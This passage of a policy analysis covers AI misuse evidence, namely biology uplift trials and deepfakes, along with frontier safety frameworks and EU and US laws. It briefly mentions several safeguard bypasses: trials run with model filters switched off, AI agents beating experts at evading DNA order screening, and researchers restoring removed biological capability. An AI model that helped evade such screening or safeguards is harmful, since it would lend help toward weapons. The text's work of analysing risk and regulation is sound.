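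That test compares a model with an expert, but uplift depends on what a person can do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is about three and a half.

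On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent and those without scored 5 per cent. The novices with AI did slightly better than the experts had done without it, but much worse than the latest models do alone. They may have trailed those models partly because they used older ones, and probably also because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

Companies now run their own uplift trials before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes one of the newest. The company asked novices to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task and graded the plans on 14 points. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the group was too small for a statistically significant result.

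Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, rather than with the internet. That fits the idea of marginal risk, since an attacker who can already use Kimi K3 gains nothing from a second model that is no better. But if every company measures only against the best model already available, each release can look harmless while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would reveal that growth.

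### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with physical work. The team, mostly at the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The chatbots were the leading models of summer 2025, with their safety filters switched off.

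The participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks.

Only nine people succeeded, four with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate, so the main result alone cannot exclude a substantial benefit.

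The trial had little statistical power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and completed one of the more basic ones about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller stages, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had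 finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

Nothing in the trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 could produce the hundredfold increase in capable people that Hendrycks and colleagues had imagined. However, because 6.6 per cent of the comparison group succeeded, the trial could not have shown more than about a fifteenfold increase, even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

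A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing. But they were students paid by the hour, working half days for two months, and someone determined might keep at it for years. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why good answers do not guarantee a finished experiment

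The virology test and the laboratory trial measure different things, so models could beat experts at troubleshooting in the first and still make little difference in the second to people who badly needed help with it. An expert writes each test question, describing the problem in the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A beginner first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and then describe it without knowing which details are important. A beginner may also spend a week acting on a wrong answer that an expert may recognize at once. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

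Laboratory work also has many stages, and a failure at one can waste all the others. If a procedure has ten stages and a beginner gets each right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all ten is about 11 per cent. If AI raises the success rate at each stage to 85 per cent, that chance rises to about 20 per cent. The trial was more forgiving than this because participants could retry. But the example shows how a model can be right most of the time and still leave most people unable to finish, and how a modest improvement at every stage could nearly double the number who do.

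Some skills are also hard to learn from text, such as recognising by eye that a sample looks healthy. Biologists call this kind of practical know-how tacit knowledge. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands. People who used the chatbots more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. In the AI group, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to a chatbot.

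Researchers dispute how much of the failure was due to tacit knowledge. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked closely at a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group made that choice correctly but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made it look as if the others had failed at the hands-on lab work.

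But the notebooks suggested that a good part of the failure happened before anyone needed manual skill. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Only 29 had gone into the practical stage with an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. Choosing an approach is the kind of problem a chatbot ought to help with, but the transcripts showed that the chatbots had often given wrong advice.

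Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. That inference is reasonable, but it comes from checking written answers, the kind of evidence that misled the forecasters before. They also admit that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed later for some other reason.

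There is even less evidence on defences for biology. The organisers of the laboratory trial gave participants their materials, so the trial did not test whether suppliers would have refused to provide them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a benchmark in which AI agents outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included evading the screening of DNA orders. It also describes a developer who left dangerous data out of a biological model's training, after which other researchers restored some of the missing ability. Both results concern software, and neither shows how often a real order would get past screening.

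### What the two kinds of evidence can support

For attacks that may fail, Anderljung and Hazell's formula for total harm needs one more term:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Almost every attempt to make a sexual deepfake now succeeds, so the total harm depends mainly on the number of attempts and the severity of each. Surveys and image counts give a rough idea of the number of attempts. Victims' accounts show how serious the harm can be, but nobody has estimated its average severity. This evidence is enough to justify action against the people and companies responsible, but not to determine whether the problem doubled last year or whether a new law has reduced it.

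Uplift studies are far better controlled, but they measure only how AI changes the chance of success, not how many people would attempt a biological attack or how many would die in one. A 1.4-fold increase in a negligible chance is still negligible, though it would matter a great deal if capable groups were already trying. The studies do support the narrower conclusions that AI makes beginners much better at biology problems on a computer and that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many of them into competent laboratory workers.

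No one has confirmed an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, but this is very weak evidence about how likely one is. If such attacks happened at random at a steady rate, four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, would rule out with 95 per cent confidence only rates above about three attacks every four years. No serious estimate is anywhere near that high. Four years without an attack would be likely whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, because the models have changed so much in that time.

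Better data on deepfakes would come from asking a representative sample the same survey questions every year, with separate answers for images that victims have seen and images they only suspect exist. For biology, it would come from laboratory trials with current models and more participants, including people who already know some science. Most uplift experiments have studied complete beginners, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training may gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer.

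## 2023 to 2026: which misuse counts as catastrophic for AI companies and the EU

AI companies had to decide which misuse to prepare for before there was much evidence about either deepfakes or biology. Since 2023, several have published frontier safety policies, in which they promise to test new models for certain dangers and to delay or restrict any they find too dangerous. OpenAI's policy has always covered biological weapons. It covered persuasion until April 2025, and it has never had a category for sexual deepfakes. The European Union, by contrast, began in December 2026 to apply the heaviest fines in its AI law to systems that make sexual deepfakes, while researchers doubt that the law covers specialised biology models.

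### How a frontier safety policy works

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, the company picks a risk to track and describes how a model could contribute to severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make that harm much more likely. Before releasing a model, the company tests whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must put certain safeguards in place before release.

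OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft, and may release it only with strong safeguards against misuse. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. In that case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

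OpenAI relies mainly on automated tests and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials or reviews by outside experts, when it needs more evidence. It tests versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. Its safeguards can include training the model to refuse, monitoring for dangerous use, and limiting access to people the company trusts. A group of senior staff recommends whether to release the model, but OpenAI's leadership decides and can reject the advice.

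The biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline of the kind that Reflection's trial lacked. Another clause weakens the commitment by allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the new policy by warning of a race to the bottom. The conditions make the clause stricter than its critics suggested, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

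### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and models acting on their own. Persuasion meant a model's ability to change what people believe or do, for example through propaganda before an election. It was still on the list in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris, but OpenAI removed it two months later.

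The category overlapped with political deepfakes, but much less with other kinds, such as sexual images and cloned voices. Those had no category of their own in 2023, so the 2025 change did not demote them.

The 2025 version introduced five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
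- **Severe:** the harm could reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and pointed to its definition of severe harm, but did not go through the criteria one by one. Biological risk fits them better than most risks do. A pandemic would clearly be severe and irreversible, and researchers can test parts of the path to an attack. It is less certain whether AI adds enough to make the danger "net new", because the uplift studies had mixed results.

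The criteria cover more than the severity of harm. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower category, for risks that need more research, although it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, which prevents anyone from fully studying the problem in the open, and that an attacker would also need scarce materials. A company that tracks only what it can measure may leave out serious dangers that it has no good way to test for.

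Sexual deepfakes might also fail the criteria, depending on how one counts the harm. No single image gravely injures thousands of people, but OpenAI's definition does not specify whether the harm must come from a single event. At the rate found in the ten-country survey, a country of 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims, and if 1% of them suffered grave psychological injury, that would be 11,000 people. The "net new" criterion is harder to meet, since people were already making such images in bulk with a Telegram bot in 2020, though one chatbot producing millions of them in nine days is arguably a new scale.

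OpenAI continued to work on persuasion by other means. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists them: the Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as provenance records, which show where a file came from. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops a technical standard for these records, and it supported provenance bills in Florida and California.

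These measures apply to individual users, requests and outputs, while a capability threshold applies to the model itself and can delay its release for everyone. A company can close the account of a user who breaks a usage rule, usually after the person has made something. A filter can refuse a particular request, and a provenance mark can help a viewer tell where content came from. After OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, no persuasion test result could delay a release under the policy.

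Several critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that it made little sense to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals" such as children or people living under authoritarian governments. Harris had used "existential" in the same personal sense in London, but harm of this kind does not necessarily meet OpenAI's threshold. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the general approach of defending only against attacks that someone can describe in detail, and objects to dropping persuasion entirely.

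An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision by arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. That fairly describes the evidence, and persuasion can also be useful. In one study, chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. But the danger may still be large even though it is hard to test for, which is a reason to watch a model closely after release.

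Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, worried that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their models came close to posing it. She also complained that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety tests. Under a voluntary policy, a company sets its own definitions and can change them. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

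### Other companies, and a category that came back

Anthropic first used its stronger safeguards in May 2025, also because of CBRN weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with additional filters against help with such weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI has since adopted the same practice for some of its models. This is reasonable for a danger as severe as a pandemic, but it means that the safeguards are not evidence that a model gives attackers much help.

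In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category from its policy, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in important situations, on a scale that would cause severe harm. The companies' different decisions about roughly the same ability suggest that "too hard to measure" was a judgement about how to use a policy rather than a settled fact about persuasion.

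New laws then led OpenAI to bring the category back into its own documents. In May 2026, it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets EU and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It also uses a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The older policy's threshold was thousands of casualties.

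The new policy has three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on that risk "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release may be better than testing before it. The law has made OpenAI name the risk and report on its approach, but the policy still defines no level of persuasive ability at which the company would hold a model back.

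The older policy remains in use, and OpenAI describes it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the policy's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### Separate duties in one European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers deepfakes and the dangers of the most capable models in separate parts, which impose different duties.

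Article 50 deals with disclosure. Companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for obviously artistic or satirical work. These rules target deception, so they do little about sexual deepfakes.

Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act deal with "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Recital 110, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, includes among these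 risks both lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and disinformation that threatens democracy, so a systemic risk need not involve deaths.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the same four as the main categories in its sample policy for developers. OpenAI's governance policy follows them too, which is why manipulation reappeared there. That policy's definition of manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, so a large campaign of political deepfakes could qualify, but a sexual deepfake of a private person would not.

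The Code mentions NCII and child sexual abuse material in an appendix that helps companies look for additional systemic risks. A company must consider whether such content from its model could amount to a systemic risk, but the full assessment is required only if the company concludes that it could. Companies do not make this decision for biological weapons, because the Code already classifies them as a systemic risk.

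The list became shorter while experts were drafting the Code. The first draft, from November 2024, also included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. In April 2025 Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were worried because they believed a later draft had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. Manipulation was still covered, however. An earlier METR sample policy, based mainly on the third draft, already listed harmful manipulation as one of four known risks. The complaint was probably about wider harm to democracy and fundamental rights, which a company can cause without a deliberate manipulation campaign.

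### The 2026 ban on "nudification"

Disclosure and the duties on systemic risk did little to help a woman whose classmate or colleague had made a fake nude of her. In 2026 the EU added a third approach, a ban on sexualized deepfakes. The Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify it and postpone some duties. The Grok images appeared after that proposal. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, they included a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, and the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak initiated the ban. Negotiators reached a political agreement in May. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

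The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two entries to the Act's list of forbidden practices. One covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The EU justifies the ban by the severity of the harm to individuals, including lasting psychological damage, and by the scale of abuse that AI makes possible, and it did not have to show that the images threaten society as a whole.

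A provider breaks the law if its app is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if its general-use system foreseeably and repeatably produces this material, without major technical changes, because the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text suggests removing harmful training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering results and acting on reports of misuse. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, for example whether it is open-weight.

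The definition covers fewer kinds of images than those that caused the public outrage behind the ban. "Intimate parts" includes genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and the regulation excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Many of the Grok images put women in swimwear or underwear. The reported picture of Busch in a bikini, though humiliating, might therefore have been legal under the ban, but other European or national laws could still apply.

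The ban also covers people who use AI to make this material on purpose, but only if they count as "deployers", which the AI Act generally defines to exclude personal, non-professional users. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would therefore usually fall under criminal law, while the company that sold him the tool could face a fine under the AI Act. That division makes some sense, because a regulator can deal with a few hundred companies far more easily than with every user.

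The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). New generators have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers of systems already on the market before then had until 2 December. The duties on systemic risk kept their original start date of August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

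A company that breaks the EU's ban can pay up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI content is €15 million or 3 per cent, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and it is the same for a developer that neglects its duties on systemic risk. The company behind a nudification app can therefore face a heavier fine than a chatbot developer that failed to assess whether its model could help with a biological weapon. The difference reflects how sure the legislators were. They could ban outright an app with almost no legitimate use, but a capable chatbot has many good uses and only an uncertain connection with weapons, so its developer has to investigate and reduce the risk.

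It is too early to tell whether the ban works. On its first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law for online platforms. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. UA.News, summarising a Politico report, cites a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's own AI Office will handle systems built into very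 large platforms, such as Grok on X, so those cases should depend less on national delays.

### An image generator and a biology model under the same rules

Applying the rules to two products makes the differences clearer. The first is a general image generator that makes pictures from written descriptions. The second is a model such as ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale trained on protein data. ESM3 can predict missing information about a protein and propose new proteins.

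| Rule | Image generator | Biology model such as ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tracked risks (if OpenAI made the model) | No category for sexual images or fraud | Biological and chemical weapons |
| EU ban on intimate fakes and child abuse material | Applies if the system is made for this, or readily does it without adequate safeguards | Does not apply |
| EU marking and disclosure | Applies | Probably does not apply, since the results are protein data |
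| EU duties for general-purpose models | Likely above 10²³ training operations, if the model can do a wide enough range of tasks | Probably do not apply |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Only for a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission designates | Only if the Commission first treats the model as general-purpose |

OpenAI's policy would treat the biology model as the more serious risk, while the EU's rules regulate the image generator much more strictly. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but should.

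Only a general-purpose model can have "systemic risk" in the Act's sense, and ESM3 may not count as one. The Act requires such a model to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not define generality. One recital points to models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Another gives text, audio, images and video as typical material for general-purpose models. ESM3 can perform many different tasks, but almost all of them involve proteins.

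In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted the definition in a way that excludes ESM3. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasoned that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across many subjects. It gave a model trained specifically to model physical systems as one example that falls outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

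Qureshi and colleagues reply that parts of the Act suggest biology models can qualify as models with systemic risk. Recital 110 covers lower barriers to weapons, and an annex on designating models with systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of data. It would be strange to mention them if no biology model could ever qualify. This is their best legal argument, but it is not conclusive, because a general chatbot can also work with biological sequences and the annex might refer to such models.

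They also give the training computation of the smallest ESM3 as 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's rough threshold, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion units they cite, the smallest version would have needed about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, so it would have had to go through its data some 165 times to reach their figure. The error matters because their argument concentrates on this version, which anyone can download and which probably fails the test on computing power as well as the one on language. The largest version passes on computing power and would also have been above the special threshold for biological models in Biden's revoked order, but users can reach it only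 through EvolutionaryScale's servers, where the company filters requests.

Researchers also disagree about whether ESM3 is dangerous enough to need these duties. Qureshi and colleagues used a seven-step model of a biological attack and judged that ESM3 might make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they took no measurements. Their model also combines practical barriers, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into a single step. Other researchers they cite think current biology tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The large uplift trials do not resolve this disagreement because they mostly tested chatbots with beginners.

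They suggest several remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, or revise its guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one science. Parliament and the member states could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose, which would be clearer but slower. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls or its proposed Biotech Act. Changing the guidelines looks like the easiest first step, because the Commission can do it alone.

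Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because one model can have so many uses. Regulators then fall back on features such as computing power, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. They would regulate particular uses instead. The nudification ban comes close to this approach, since it depends on what a system produces and how well the provider prevents abuse. The approach is harder to apply to biology, where a rule that takes effect only once someone makes a weapon may come too late. Under any of the proposed remedies, new duties could restrict successors to ESM3's small version but not the copies people already have.

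## 2024 to 2026: separate American laws for deepfakes and for catastrophic risk

The EU dealt with deepfakes and dangerous models in separate parts of one law, while American lawmakers have written separate laws for them. At the federal level, they have done much more about sexual deepfakes than about catastrophic risk. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake. But since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, binding rules on the most capable models have come mainly from the states, and Congress is debating whether to stop states from making such rules.

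### California in September 2024

California's laws matter beyond the state because many AI companies have their headquarters there. On 17 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. According to *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content at certain times, AB 2839 extended a ban on knowingly distributing such content, and AB 2355 required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI.

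Two days later he signed three more bills, summarised in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). SB 926 made it a crime to create and distribute a realistic sexual image of a real person with intent to cause that person serious emotional distress. SB 981 required social media platforms to let people report sexual deepfakes of themselves, to block the images during an investigation, and to remove them permanently if the reports proved correct. Senator Aisha Wahab, who wrote both bills, argued that ordinary people lack the power celebrities have to get such images removed from the internet within a day. SB 942 required widely used AI generators to put hidden provenance marks in their output.

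On 29 September Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, publish their safety protocols and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as mass casualties from CBRN weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

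In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He contrasted it with the bills he had signed that month on "specific, known risks", and had named deepfakes as a current risk.

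The case of ESM3 supports the point about specialised models, but that is a reason to extend the bill to more models rather than to have no bill. In a reply published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. Newsom's demand for evidence is much easier to meet for deepfakes than for an engineered pandemic. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he did not explain what evidence short of one would be enough.

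### The election laws in court

The election laws faced legal challenges almost at once. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", had used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris in a mock campaign advertisement that made her appear to call herself the ultimate diversity hire. Newsom denounced the video, although Kohls had labelled it as parody. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say on their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), that they sued within minutes of the governor signing the bills. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Musk's company X later brought their own challenges.

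The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a great deal of false speech, including some deliberate lies. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that it had a compelling reason and chose the least restrictive way to act on it. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided that AB 2839 failed this test (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

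Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason for the law, citing robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice resembling Joe Biden's told people not to vote. But he found the law far too broad. It punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, which is viewpoint discrimination. Fraud and defamation law require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Anyone who received a fake could sue, even over a repost.

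Mendez suggested narrower laws. California could ban false claims about when and where to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue. It could also pay for public education about AI. AB 2839 had allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but he thought a mandatory label would "kill the joke".

Mendez also gave weight to evidence that fact-checking could serve the same purpose as a ban. California's expert had testified that false content spreads too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert answered that tools such as Grok and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, were already correcting false content at scale. Corrections help least against a convincing fake released as the polls open, the case that worried Chesney and Citron most. But the counts of election deepfakes from 2024 suggest that AI had added little to political deception so far, which makes a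 broad ban harder to defend.

The court blocked AB 2655, the law on platforms, for a different reason. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, preempts AB 2655. He therefore did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech. California appealed, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that X and the video platform Rumble asked the appeals court to keep the law blocked.

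Laws on sexual deepfakes are easier to defend under the First Amendment because they protect a particular person who has suffered harm, as defamation law does, and seldom restrict political argument. Section 230 could still be a problem for state laws that order platforms to remove such images, as SB 981 does.

Free-speech law hardly limits rules on catastrophic risk, because testing a model and protecting it from theft are not speech. A developer might argue that a duty to publish a safety plan forces it to speak. If a court agreed, it would strike down only that duty, whereas the AB 2839 ruling struck down the whole law.

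### The Take It Down Act

Section 230 is an act of Congress, so Congress can give platforms duties that states perhaps cannot. It did so in the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers both genuine images and "digital forgeries", which are images that have been made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

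For a forgery that shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused psychological, financial or reputational harm. Images that are a matter of public concern are exempt. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime punishable by prison.

Platforms that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must take an image down within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Civil-liberties groups warned that platforms would also remove lawful material, because the Act penalises them for leaving an image up but protects them if they take one down in good faith.

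The Act punishes publication and threats, but it does not ban making an image or selling the software. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody has not broken it. Neither has the company behind the app, though it could face a large fine under the EU's ban. Like that ban, the Act covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so it would have excluded many of the Grok pictures. It is harder to say who published the explicit ones, because a user requested them but Grok's own account posted them.

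### State laws on catastrophic risk

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

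SB 53 relies more on disclosure than on control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not punish employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold SB 1047 used, so Newsom's objection about smaller, specialised models also applies to SB 53. The two bills differ mainly in how much they demand of companies.

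New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, a higher threshold than California's, or caused at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought most of the text, including the definition of catastrophic risk, into line with California's, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. By June 2026 Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three to require an outside audit.

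A threshold of 50 is far lower than Chin's or the one in OpenAI's older policy. A low threshold suits a reporting law, since a government would want to know about a model that could help kill 60 people long before a model could kill millions. It also means that an incident can meet the legal definition of catastrophic without being close to an existential risk.

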